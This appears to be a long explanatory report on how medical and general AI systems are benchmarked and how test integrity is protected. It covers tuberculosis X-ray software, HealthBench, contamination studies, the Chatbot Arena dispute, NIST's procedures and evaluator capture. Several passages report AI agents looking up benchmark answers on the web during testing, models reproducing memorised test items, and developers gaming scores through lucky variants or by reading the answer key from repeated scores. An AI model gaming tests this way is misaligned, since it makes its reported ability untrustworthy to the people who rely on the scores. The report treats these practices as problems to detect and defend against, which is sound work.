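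The second meeting, in Singapore in March 2025, drew 151 participants, 111 of them online. According to the meeting report from ITU (2025), the evaluation group was "newly re-forming" and planned toolkits to help health ministries judge AI products by their safety, effectiveness and cost. It decided that certifying or evaluating specific tools was not its job, a large retreat from 2018, when independent testing was one of the two goals. The group had a reason, since ministries also need to know whether a tool fits their clinics and is worth the money, which an accuracy score does not show. But a ministry with a toolkit still needs test results, and without independent testing it will most likely get them from the seller.

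Some topic groups kept to the original idea. The malaria group, led from Makerere University in Uganda, planned to compare detection software on Codabench, a public platform for AI competitions.

More than 700 people from 41 countries attended the third meeting, in Hangzhou in September 2026. WebWire's *Advancing AI for health* (2026), a WHO press release, describes a "benchmarking challenge" to explore how hospitals could test AI models on real patients' data without sending the data elsewhere, but it includes no scores. So eight years after the Focus Group began, its successor was again exploring how to run a benchmark.

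### Software that reads X-rays for tuberculosis

Medical AI's closest equivalent to the malaria programme developed separately, among organisations that fight tuberculosis. A chest X-ray is a good way to find people who may have the disease, but many countries with a lot of tuberculosis have few radiologists. Several companies sell software that gives each X-ray a score, usually from 0 to 100 or 0 to 1. People whose X-rays score above a chosen threshold then have a sputum test to confirm the diagnosis.

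In March 2021 WHO recommended that software may replace human readers of chest X-rays when screening people aged 15 or over for tuberculosis. The recommendation was conditional, and WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low. The evidence covered three products, CAD4TB, Lunit INSIGHT CXR and qXR, and came from independent evaluations, including some by FIND, which also ran the malaria programme, and the Stop TB Partnership, a UN-hosted organisation. When thresholds were set so that the software found about 90 per cent of cases, its specificity ranged from 23 to 66 per cent in screening and from 25 to 79 per cent among people already seeking care. Human readers' results varied about as much.

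The largest published comparison came later that year. Zhi Zhen Qin of the Stop TB Partnership and colleagues used X-rays from 23,954 people who had visited three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Everyone had also taken a sputum test called Xpert, which detects the tuberculosis bacterium's DNA and served as the reference method. The team ran five products on the same X-rays, which the developers had not seen, and compared the products with a group of Bangladeshi radiologists.

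The main measure was the **area under the curve** (AUC), the chance that the software scores a randomly chosen person with tuberculosis higher than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 50 per cent.

| Product | AUC in Dhaka |
|---|---|
| qXR, version 3 | 90.8% |
| CAD4TB, version 7 | 90.3% |
| Lunit INSIGHT CXR, version 4.9 | 88.6% |
| InferRead DR, version 2 | 84.9% |
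| JF CXR-1, version 2 | 84.9% |

All five AI systems did better than the radiologists. But WHO's target for a test of this kind is a specificity of at least 70 per cent at a sensitivity of 90 per cent, and only qXR (74.3 per cent) and CAD4TB (72.9 per cent) reached it.

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, of whom 200 have tuberculosis. Software that just meets the target refers 180 of them for sputum tests, along with 2,940 of the 9,800 people without tuberculosis. The laboratory does 3,120 tests instead of 10,000, and the programme misses 20 cases. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the programme spends the money it saves. If the savings pay for screening three times as many people, the programme will find far more cases than it would have by testing all of the original 10,000.

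Two further comparisons tested more products, 12 each. Codlin and colleagues (2021) used 1,032 X-rays from Vietnam. Six products matched an expert reader, and a seventh matched only a less experienced one. Qin and colleagues (2024) used X-rays from a national survey in South Africa, taken from 258 people with confirmed tuberculosis and 516 without. Lunit and a product called Nexus had the highest AUCs, at about 90 per cent, while three products fell below 80 per cent.

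These studies had real patients, a laboratory result for each patient, and products compared by name, all of which the Focus Group's topic groups mostly lacked. In both Bangladesh and South Africa, the products generally did worse in older people and in those who had had tuberculosis before, whose lungs may be scarred.

Xpert, the reference method, misses some cases, so the Dhaka study will have counted some correct alarms as false ones. A product's rank also depends on where it is tested. Lunit came third in Dhaka and shared first place in South Africa. The software versions and patients both differed, so nobody can tell from the rankings alone whether the software had improved or the South African patients suited it better.

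### A threshold for each clinic and each version

A health worker who uses this software needs a threshold, and even a good AUC does not provide one, because it depends only on how the software ranks people. If a company's update halved every score, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same. But a clinic that kept its old threshold of 60 would send nobody for a sputum test, because the highest possible score would now be 50.

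Real updates are less extreme, but Qin and colleagues found in South Africa that suitable thresholds varied notably between products, between versions of the same product, and between groups of patients. With a threshold chosen in Dhaka, a South African district where old lung scars are common might send far too many people for testing, or miss people with HIV, whose tuberculosis often looks different on an X-ray.

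Reference materials address the same problem for blood tests by giving laboratories a common unit. Tuberculosis scores have no such unit, so WHO and TDR, a UN-backed programme for research on tropical diseases, published a toolkit in 2021 to help countries set their own thresholds. A tuberculosis programme uses the software to screen local people, tests their sputum, and chooses a threshold score that finds enough cases.

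That requires testing many people. If 2 per cent of those screened have tuberculosis, a programme must test 2,500 people to find 50 cases. If the software detects 45 of the 50 at the chosen threshold, its true sensitivity could be from about 80 to 97 per cent. Companies update their software frequently, and few clinics can repeat this work each time. WHO's review covered version 6 of CAD4TB, while the Dhaka comparison, published the same year, used version 7.

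WHO's recommendation covers a class of software, so a new product does not need its own. WHO expects independent evidence that the product performs at least as well as those WHO has reviewed. A stored collection of X-rays makes this quick to check. Unlike the malaria programme's blood samples, the X-rays are not used up, so they can be used to test any number of new versions, as long as developers never get access to them. Testing on them does not show how a new version will perform on patients unlike those in the collection, so a country still has to set its threshold locally.

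### Taking the model to the hospitals

The Focus Group wanted hospitals to send their data to a central platform. MedPerf, a system from the industry-backed non-profit MLCommons, instead uses **federated testing**, in which the data stays at the hospitals. A committee defines the task, the data format and the scoring rule. Each hospital prepares its data accordingly, downloads the models, runs them on its own computers and sends back only the scores.

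It removes much of the legal difficulty that held up the Focus Group, since no patient's record leaves the building. The largest trial was a competition to outline brain tumours on scans, described in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (2025). Thirty-two institutions in several parts of the world ran the competitors' models on their own scans. The usual score for this task measures how much the model's outline overlaps with the expert's:

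overlap = 2 × (area in both outlines) / (area in the model's outline + area in the expert's outline)

A perfect match scores 1, and outlines that do not overlap score 0. On average, the models performed well at unfamiliar hospitals, but the worst results revealed failures on particular kinds of data. An average can hide such failures. For example, a model that scores 0.90 at 31 hospitals and 0.30 at one other still averages 0.88. A central test set drawn from two or three famous hospitals would probably have missed these failures.

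Federated testing is roughly the reverse of proficiency testing, because every hospital runs the same model on its own samples. A bad result at one hospital could mean that the model fails on that hospital's scanner or patients, or that the hospital's experts drew the outlines badly, and outsiders cannot look at the scans to find out which. To help find the cause, every hospital could also run the models on a small public set of scans. If one hospital's scores on that set were wrong, its set-up would be at fault.

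Others are adopting the approach, including the Global Initiative in its benchmarking challenge. AI Spectrum India's *Federated Intelligence Hackathon Advances Privacy-Preserving Health AI* (2026) reports that India's National Health Authority and the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur launched a benchmarking platform in January 2026 that also leaves institutions in control of their data.

### Assurance laboratories

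In the United States, the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and others, proposed a network of **assurance laboratories**. Nigam Shah and colleagues, including officials from the FDA and the health department, described the idea in *JAMA* in December 2023. A developer would take its model to a laboratory with access to a health system's data. The laboratory would test the model, including on different groups of patients, and report the results in a standard form that hospitals could compare.

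This is the arrangement most like WHO's performance evaluation. The coalition's 2024 draft rules for certifying the laboratories drew on ISO 17025, the standard that WHO's auditors apply. The draft also required laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest with developers.

A laboratory would have two advantages over federated testing. Its staff could look at the cases a model got wrong, and a developer would deal with one organisation instead of 32. But its patients would come from only one place or a few. A hospital in rural Alabama might see results only for patients at a big Boston hospital, and the tuberculosis studies showed that results can change from one population to the next. Several laboratories with very different patients would reduce the problem, but each hospital would still need some check of its own.

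A regulator could do the testing instead. Obermeyer (2025), in *Obermeyer Written Testimony*, told the US Congress that the FDA relies on long, opaque reviews and should concentrate on measuring how well AI predicts outcomes in representative, previously unseen data. Obermeyer argued that this would be faster and would help small companies. Testing this way would suit software that answers a narrow question, such as whether a patient has tuberculosis, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot, which has no single outcome to predict.

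### Benchmarks for language models

OpenAI published HealthBench in May 2025 to test chatbots on health questions. The model has to write the next reply in each of 5,000 conversations. 262 physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria specific to each conversation, such as which facts a good reply should include or whether it avoids technical jargon. Another model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, decides which criteria each reply meets, as HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) explains.

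Each criterion carries points, and some carry negative points for harmful content. Suppose a reply can earn 7 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 5 for asking about other medicines and 3 for plain language, and can lose 8 for suggesting an unsafe dose. A reply that meets the ambulance and plain-language criteria but also suggests the unsafe dose scores (7 + 3 − 8) / 15, or 13 per cent. One that meets only the ambulance criterion scores 47 per cent. The weights are therefore medical judgements about how far harmful advice should offset good advice, and physicians sometimes disagree even about whether a reply meets a criterion.

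When the benchmark launched, OpenAI's o3 scored 60 per cent and its older GPT-4o scored 32 per cent. On a harder subset of 1,000 conversations, GPT-5 reached 46 per cent in August 2025, compared with 32 per cent for o3. These models are now old, but the rise in scores shows progress as the benchmark measures it. However, a model may also gain points by writing longer replies that touch on more of the criteria.

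HealthBench is open, so anyone can run it and check the questions, but this also means nobody can stop developers from training on it. The same company wrote the benchmark, supplied the grader and entered several of the models.

MedHELM, from Stanford University, has a broader range of tasks. Its designers began by asking what clinicians do all day. With the help of 29 clinicians they drew up a list of 121 tasks in five categories, including writing notes and handling administration as well as making decisions. They then assembled 35 benchmarks to cover the list, some of them based on hospital records that outsiders cannot see. (For comparison, the medical licensing questions that dominated earlier testing cover only a small part of the list.)

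In the first results, from 2025, nine models scored between 0.74 and 0.85 out of 1 on writing clinical notes but only 0.53 to 0.63 on administration. A hospital that wanted help with billing would have learned little from the models' exam results. A jury of AI models marked the open-ended answers. Clinicians agreed only modestly with each other, and the jury agreed with them about as well.

The designers ranked models by **win rate**, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins. DeepSeek R1 led with 66 per cent, followed by o3-mini with 64. A model's win rate depends on which other models are included. A model that beats five of its eight rivals on a task has a win rate of 62.5 per cent. Adding a very weak model that it beats would raise the figure to 67 per cent. Win rates from different years are therefore comparable only if they cover the same models.

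The table sets out who controls each part of the testing.

| Scheme | Who holds the test data | Who runs the test |
|---|---|---|
| Focus Group's plan | A central platform | The platform |
| Tuberculosis comparisons | Research organisations | The same organisations |
| MedPerf | Each hospital | Each hospital |
| Assurance laboratories (proposed) | Laboratories with health-system data | The laboratories |
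| HealthBench | Everyone, since it is public | Anyone, including developers |
| MedHELM | Partly public, partly restricted | Stanford, and others for the public part |

Many users of medical AI rely on none of these. The Agency Fund, which supports non-profit organisations that build AI tools, finds that most of them test with their own methods, which others cannot repeat. The fund has some interest in saying this because it has started a benchmarking programme for health, but its finding is consistent with what governments said at the Singapore meeting.

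### Do better scores help patients?

A ministry could have an accurate benchmark and still not know whether patients will be better off. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that leading models now outscore most physicians on structured clinical tests. But nearly half of clinical AI studies use simulated cases instead of real patients, and clinical evidence lags behind the number of devices the FDA authorises.

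At least one randomised trial has tested tuberculosis software. MacPherson and colleagues (2021) assigned 1,462 adults with a cough at a clinic in Malawi to usual care, to HIV testing, or to HIV testing plus a chest X-ray read by CAD4TB. Within 56 days, 15 people in the X-ray group had started tuberculosis treatment, compared with eight in the HIV-testing group and five in usual care. Half of those 15 started within a day or so, while the median delay under usual care was 11 days. Starting treatment sooner is a benefit that an AUC cannot measure. However, few patients in the trial started treatment, and the trial cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the X-ray itself, which patients under usual care did not routinely get.

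The evidence on chatbots is more worrying. Researchers at Oxford gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some could consult one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would. When given the situations directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than the control group. Users left out important details or did not pick the right suggestion from the several the models offered. Neither the models' scores on medical exam questions nor tests with simulated patients predicted these failures.

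One of the three models, GPT-4o, was also used in AI Consult, an assistant that checked clinicians' work at 15 clinics in Nairobi and warned them of possible mistakes. Penda Health, which runs the clinics, and OpenAI studied 39,849 patient visits, though both had an interest in a good result. Clinicians with the assistant made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors, as judged by independent physicians. Their patients were not significantly more likely to report feeling better, though most would have recovered anyway.

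GPT-4o scored only 32 per cent on HealthBench. If the versions were similar, a model with that score helped trained clinicians in one tool and did nothing for the public in another. The difference lay in who used the model and how. A score can still help to rule out poor models, as it did for malaria kits. To find out whether a higher score means more benefit, researchers would have to use several models with different scores in the same setting and compare patients' outcomes. The tuberculosis products would suit such a study because independent teams have already ranked them and it is easy to count how many people start treatment.

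## Can a shared AI test set be kept secret?

Researchers can run every new version of tuberculosis software on the same stored X-rays, as long as developers never obtain the images. Makers of blood tests gain much less from a leak. If a company had obtained a vial from the malaria programme's panel, it would soon have used up the sample. The obvious way to detect that sample better would have been to make the kit more sensitive, which would also help real patients. An AI developer who obtains a test question can copy it without limit and train a model to answer it correctly, even if the model gets no better at anything else.

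*CoEval* (2026) shows on a small scale how memorising published questions can inflate a model's score. Researchers trained a tiny model to memorise 200 published science questions. It then got all of them right, while GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, scored 84.5 per cent. On 100 new questions of the same kind, the tiny model scored 74 per cent and GPT-4o mini scored 81 per cent. The tiny model's fall from 100 to 74 per cent could not be due to chance, though the seven-point gap between the two models could be.

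### How much contamination inflates scores

A good way to measure contamination is to write new questions that closely match the old ones and test the same models on both sets. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, the school maths benchmark, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their employer, the data company Scale AI, had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models.

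If the new problems had been harder, models would have done worse on them even without contamination. The team therefore matched the new problems to GSM8K on the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers, then checked whether the two sets were comparable. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8 per cent of the time, close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 new ones. Two models trained on data from before GSM8K existed did about equally well on both sets.

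The worst models scored about 8 per cent lower on the new problems. For a model that gets about 80 per cent right, the standard error of the difference between two sets of this size is about 1.6 points, so the drop is unlikely to be luck. The leading models showed little or no drop. Either their developers had kept GSM8K out of the training data, or the models reasoned well enough to solve the new problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues leaned towards the second explanation, because the largest Mistral model was the only one in its family without a drop, and the company probably hadn't cleaned the data for that model alone.

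Those models are now old. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports tests of four recent base models, which have been trained on large amounts of text but not yet trained to be assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a question from a benchmark, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test set with their answers, sometimes in the original order. One reproduced the misspelling "examble". The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the reference answer.

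| Base model | Leaked from HumanEval (programming) | Leaked from GSM8K | Average score on 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

Baidu's ERNIE falls from first to last, but the adjustment in the final column is harsh. A model that has memorised 96.3 per cent of HumanEval cannot get an adjusted score above 3.7 per cent, however well it programs. ERNIE scored 91 per cent on GSM8K overall, and the published figures imply that it got roughly 86 per cent of the unleaked problems right. Either it had memorised more than the researchers detected, or it could have solved most of the leaked problems anyway. The leak makes ERNIE's scores untrustworthy but does not show how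 much too high they are. Testing it on a matched set of new questions would give a better estimate.

Finished assistants also show signs of leaks. In one task, a model must harmonise a melody in the style of Bach, without being given the range of each voice. When the researchers prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, the list included the four ranges that the hidden tests check. During normal work, its output included hidden requirements of this kind on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. This evidence is weaker than word-for-word copying, because an AI judge counted the cases and a model trained on Bach's music could guess some of the rules.

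Reddy (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, reworded 100 questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects. The accuracy of six leading models fell by 7 points on average. The less direct wording may have caused some of that drop, since it could make a question harder even for a model that had never seen the original.

### How questions get out

Many benchmarks are posted online so that anyone can run them, and developers collect training data from the internet. OpenAI used one of its models to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited one task and its fix when given only the task's identification number.

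An agent with web access can look up the answers during a test, even if it wasn't trained on them. NIST describes how Scale AI caught models doing this. When Scale AI blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks, performance on the affected questions fell by about 15 per cent.

Outsiders usually have to test a closed model by sending questions to its developer's servers, as Zhang and colleagues did with GSM1k. They believed that developers did not normally train on such questions, but held back a small number of finished problems in case this was wrong. If a later model does much better on the problems that were sent than on those held back, the sent problems have probably leaked. But a small reserve can detect only a large leak. With 1,000 problems sent, 200 held back and scores near 80 per cent, the gap would have to exceed about six percentage points to stand out from chance.

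The people who write and check test questions can leak them. Each GSM1k problem passed from its writer to a reviewer, then to a second person who solved it, and then to an auditing team. A contractor who also writes training material for a developer could reuse a question, perhaps unintentionally. An evaluator can limit the damage by showing each contractor only a small share of the questions. Sponsors may also receive the questions, as OpenAI did with the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

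**The scores.** Even if nobody outside ever sees a question, a developer can learn from repeated scores.

### Picking the luckiest of many scores

Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 questions, and a developer submits 100 variants of a model. All are equally good, with a true accuracy of 50 per cent. The standard error of each score is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points

If the errors are independent, the best of 100 scores will on average be 2.5 standard errors too high, or about 4 points. The developer can then announce a score of 54 per cent for a model no better than the other 99.

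| Variants submitted | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 10 | 2.4 points |
| 100 | 4.0 points |
| 1,000 | 5.1 points |

Variants of one model tend to get the same questions right, which makes the problem smaller. If their scores had a correlation of 0.75, the excess for 100 variants would halve to 2 points. A larger test would also reduce the excess, to about 1.3 points with 10,000 questions and independent errors.

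A developer can also use scores to work out the answers. Suppose a developer submits answers to yes-or-no questions and learns how many are right. Changing one answer and resubmitting raises or lowers the total by one, which reveals the correct answer. A thousand resubmissions would reveal the whole key to a thousand-question test. Reporting scores only as whole percentages would make this much harder, but would not stop a developer from picking the model variant that scored highest by chance.

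### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site calculates each model's score from the votes, much like a chess rating. A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64 per cent of the votes between them, excluding ties.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined data on 2 million of these contests and found that some companies tested many unreleased variants at once and could choose which one to make public. Meta had 27 private variants on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. The paper's conference abstract adds that an unnamed provider with 27 variants made one public in second place.

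The team then submitted two identical copies of a model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The paper also describes a simulation, but in one place it gives the result as a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and in another as a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants.

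Arena, which runs the site, replied that the simulated gains depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants' scores varied. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, equivalent to winning 51.6 per cent of votes instead of 50, and said this gain would disappear as new visitors voted. Arena also said that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena planned to mark the resulting model's score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

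Chance can explain the 17-point gap between the copies, as Arena rightly says, but a developer who keeps only the best score benefits from that same chance. The copies' margins of error of about 20 points suggest a standard error of about 10. The best of 27 identical variants would then start out about 20 points too high on average, which is more than in Arena's estimate but far less than 100. Arena is also right that new votes remove the excess. A fixed hidden test set receives no new votes, so the excess would remain until somebody tested the chosen model on new questions.

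The two sides also disagreed about the value of the prompts. A company that hosts its own model receives every prompt sent to that model. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 per cent of all the site's data and Google 19.2 per cent. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Arena objected that an AI judge scores the answers on ArenaHard, so the result does not show how much a model would gain in visitors' votes.

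Neither side was neutral, since many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on Arena's site, and Arena was defending its own product. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score permanently and limit how many variants a company could test at once, for example to three.

### How NIST tests face recognition

NIST already has similar rules for face recognition software. Its 1:1 test measures how well software can tell whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate, and its 1:N test measures how well it can find a person in a large collection of photographs. Such tests can be free to enter and open to developers worldwide, as in NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*.

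The developer sends NIST an encrypted copy of the finished software. NIST runs it on a few validation images to check that it gives the same output as on the developer's computers, then runs it on the test photographs. NIST provides no training images (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019, *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions*). The software may not adapt to the test images or contact any server. If it tries to contact one, NIST stops all tests for that organisation and deletes its reports.

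NIST lets a developer submit software only once every four months, partly to limit how fast the developer can adjust it to the test data. The limit was still in force when NIST updated its rules page in April 2025. At three submissions a year, testing 100 variants would take about 33 years.

NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) also makes selective reporting difficult. NIST publishes all results under the developer's name, and a developer can withdraw without leaving a record only before NIST receives its software. In return, NIST agrees to protect the software as confidential business information and to use it only for the test.

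NIST now also requires new participants in its 1:N face recognition test to first reach a minimum accuracy in the 1:1 test (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*). This should reduce the number of weak products in the larger test.

An AI evaluator could copy the whole procedure for models that anyone can download. This is harder for a large closed model, because running it takes a lot of expensive hardware and the developer would have to hand over the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The developer has good reason to refuse, since stolen weights could harm it far more than leaked questions would harm an evaluator.

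### Hiding the model and the questions from each other

**Secure computing** could reduce this problem. Some processors have a protected area, called a secure enclave, whose contents even the computer's owner should not be able to read. A test would work like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that will run the test.
2. The developer encrypts the model, and the evaluator encrypts the questions.
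3. The processor produces a signed report that identifies the program inside the enclave.
4. Each side checks the report before releasing its decryption key.
5. The program runs the test and outputs only what both sides have agreed on, such as the score.

When a test runs inside a secure hardware enclave, the developer never sees the questions and the evaluator never receives the model's weights. But both have to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have broken into some enclaves. Some forms of encryption also allow calculations on data without decrypting it. They depend less on the hardware but are much slower, which is a serious drawback for a large model.

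If the program releases only the score, nobody can read the model's answers to find out why it failed. The government institutes that tested Llama found a fault in their software partly by reading Llama's answers. The program could send the answers to the evaluator alone, but the developer still couldn't check or challenge the marking.

The table compares the main defences.

| Defence | What it protects | Main cost or weakness |
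|---|---|---|
| Evaluator runs the model | Questions, from the developer's servers | Developer has to hand over its model |
| Limit on submissions | Scores, from tuning and lucky picks | New versions wait months for a test |
| Replacing questions | Future scores, from earlier leaks | New questions must match the old ones |
| Secure computing | Questions and model, from each other | Complicated, and faults are harder to find |
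| No-retention agreement | Questions sent to the developer's servers | Outsiders can rarely check that the developer complies |

A no-retention agreement, in which the developer promises to delete the questions and not train on them, is the cheapest of these options. It can work if the developer has more to lose from being caught than to gain from a better score. An evaluator can make cheating riskier by keeping some questions in reserve, as Zhang and colleagues did.

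Replacing the test set is the only defence in the table that still helps after a leak, but it takes a lot of work. Zhang and colleagues started with 2,108 problems to get 1,205 usable ones. Like the refilled malaria panel, the new set also has to be as hard as the old one.

Several of these defences work better together. Secure computing does not prevent lucky scores, and a limit on submissions does not help if the developer already has the questions. An evaluator that cannot get the model itself could still combine a no-retention agreement, a limit on submissions and regular replacement of the questions.

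### The cost of secrecy

Outsiders have a hard time correcting errors in a hidden test set. Because physicists had the questions and answers for some physics benchmarks, they could trace most of a model's apparent failures to faults in the benchmarks. If the questions and answers had been secret, the developer would have seen only a poor score.

Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that keeping questions or answers private can reduce contamination, but it also advises evaluators to inspect the questions by hand where possible. An evaluator that uses another organisation's hidden test may be unable to inspect them. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, has a public leaderboard but a private test set. Readers can learn the format from the illustrative examples it provides, but they cannot check the actual test questions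 for mistakes.

Hidden data can also be biased without outsiders noticing. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that leaderboards can favour models that have adapted to the formats and subjects popular on them. Outsiders would need to see the questions to tell which subjects a private test favours.

An evaluator can keep its test set secret and still look for bias in the models. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* describes a 2019 report that measured how the accuracy of nearly 200 face recognition algorithms differed between groups of people. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that differences persisted in the September 2026 results. But readers have to trust that NIST chose suitable photographs and labelled them correctly.

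One compromise is to let independent auditors inspect a random sample under a confidentiality agreement. If 5 per cent of the answers were wrong, a sample of 60 would contain at least one wrong answer about 95 per cent of the time. The audit could easily miss rarer mistakes, and outsiders would know 60 more questions.

Another option is delayed publication. Zhang and colleagues promised to release GSM1k in June 2025, or earlier if three open models of different origins reached 95 per cent on it. At the start, the evaluator could also publish a digital fingerprint of the test set, a short code calculated from its exact contents. When the questions came out, anyone could recalculate the code to check that the evaluator had not changed them. Even then, the scrutiny might come too late for buyers who had already relied on the scores.

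### Public rules and private samples

Diagnostic testing programmes can publish the rules of a test and withhold the samples. Companies in the malaria programme could know the parasite species, the two sample strengths and the pass marks without having the blood samples. The FDA's COVID-19 panel combined a common protocol with coded samples, and ITU planned a similar division for medical AI.

AI evaluators can copy much of this. They can publish the ability they want to measure, the number of questions on each topic, the scoring software, the model settings and some retired questions. Outsiders could then judge whether the test was suitable, even if they could not check each answer.

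However, detailed rules are more useful to an AI developer than to a maker of malaria kits, because the developer can generate thousands of practice questions that follow them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls this "benchmaxxing". The researchers gave two coding agents 89 programming tasks, then modified versions with different requirements or starting code. The agents scored 13.3 and 15.8 points lower on the modified versions. The changes may have made some tasks harder, but we would also expect such drops if the agents had been trained too closely on the familiar versions.

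If the hidden questions cover the real work well, a model that practises on similar questions should also get better at the work. Practice makes the score misleading when the test is much narrower than the ability it is supposed to measure. The evaluator should therefore publish the full range of tasks but keep secret the particular questions and some of the ways they vary.

How far an evaluator can go in replacing test questions and publishing the old ones depends on the subject. For school maths, an evaluator could commission 1,000 new questions for each round and publish the previous 1,000, so leaked questions would soon be out of use. For a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, few experts can write the questions, and even the retired ones may be too dangerous to publish. Outside scrutiny would then have to come from a few auditors whom both governments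 and developers trust.

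## Who pays the evaluator, and who can bend its findings?

If the questions in a weapons test have to stay secret, the public cannot check the findings and has to trust whoever ran the test. Competence does not earn that trust by itself, because a competent evaluator may still have reasons to please somebody. **Capture** is the bending of an evaluator's work towards the interests of those it tests, or of those who fund or control it. It can happen through several channels:

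- Money: the evaluator wants repeat business or another grant.
- Access: the evaluator needs something that only the company can give, such as an unreleased model.
- Staff: an employee owns shares in the company or hopes to work there.
- Choice of test: somebody with an interest in the outcome decides what the evaluator looks for.
- Publication: the results are accurate, but somebody decides which of them come out.

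An evaluator can be captured without anybody lying. Suppose 30 of 100 evaluations find a serious fault, and the companies concerned block publication of 15 of those reports. Readers then see serious faults in 15 of 85 reports, or about 18 per cent instead of 30, although every published report is correct.

### When the company pays the laboratory

Under the rules of 2024, whoever chose the laboratory for WHO's performance evaluation also paid for the work. Since January 2026 the company always pays, but it doesn't always choose. WHO now has two options:

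| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays the laboratory | The company | WHO, with the company's money |
| Who picks the laboratory | The company, subject to WHO's approval | WHO |
| Who provides the protocol | WHO | WHO |
| Who sees the results first | WHO | WHO |
| Who decides whether the product passes | WHO | WHO |
| Who owns the results | WHO | WHO |

Option A gives a laboratory a reason to be lenient, since the company can take its next product to another laboratory on the list. But WHO leaves the laboratory little room to favour the company. Their contract must be consistent with WHO's rules, and the company may not do anything that could look like an attempt to influence the result. WHO can end the evaluation if it does. WHO can also insist on Option B for particular laboratories or types of product.

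A company that expects to fail can withdraw at any time by writing to WHO, but WHO keeps the results and usually refuses the product for a year. If the company withdrew because the test was failing or likely to fail, it must also change the design before trying again.

The bench work is harder to control. A technician who knows which company is paying could read a very faint line in its favour and leave little evidence of having done so. Under the procedure, no second laboratory repeats any of the work.

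WHO also hears complaints about its own decisions. A company that disputes a decision writes to the director of the department that runs prequalification. If the company isn't satisfied with the answer, the Director-General makes the final decision. This process makes it hard for a rich manufacturer to wear WHO down in court, but it also means no outside body reviews WHO's mistakes or its decisions not to publish bad results.

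Fixed dues from member states cover only a minority of WHO's budget, and much of the rest comes from donors who specify how their money is used. A donor can hardly change a test result, but it can decide whether anyone runs the test. For example, malaria lot testing lost most of its support when a single grant ended.

### The implants that passed inspection

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants. European law required it to have a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that a government has authorised to assess medical devices. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German firm, which visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance.

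For years PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel, and it hid the evidence before inspectors arrived. French regulators uncovered the fraud in March 2010. An estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women had received the company's implants.

TÜV Rheinland said PIP had deceived it too, and that its job was to assess PIP's design documents and quality system, not to test the implants. The EU's Court of Justice partly agreed in 2017, ruling that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or examine business records, but had to act if they saw signs that a device might break the rules. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

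The case does not prove that the fees made TÜV Rheinland lenient, because a certifier with no commercial interest could also have missed the fraud if it announced its visits and never tested an implant. But a notified body that went further than the law required risked losing customers to one that did not. EU law has since removed some of that pressure by requiring every notified body to audit each manufacturer of higher-risk devices without notice at least once every five years. It also generally bars a lead auditor from auditing the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

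### A benchmark with an undisclosed sponsor

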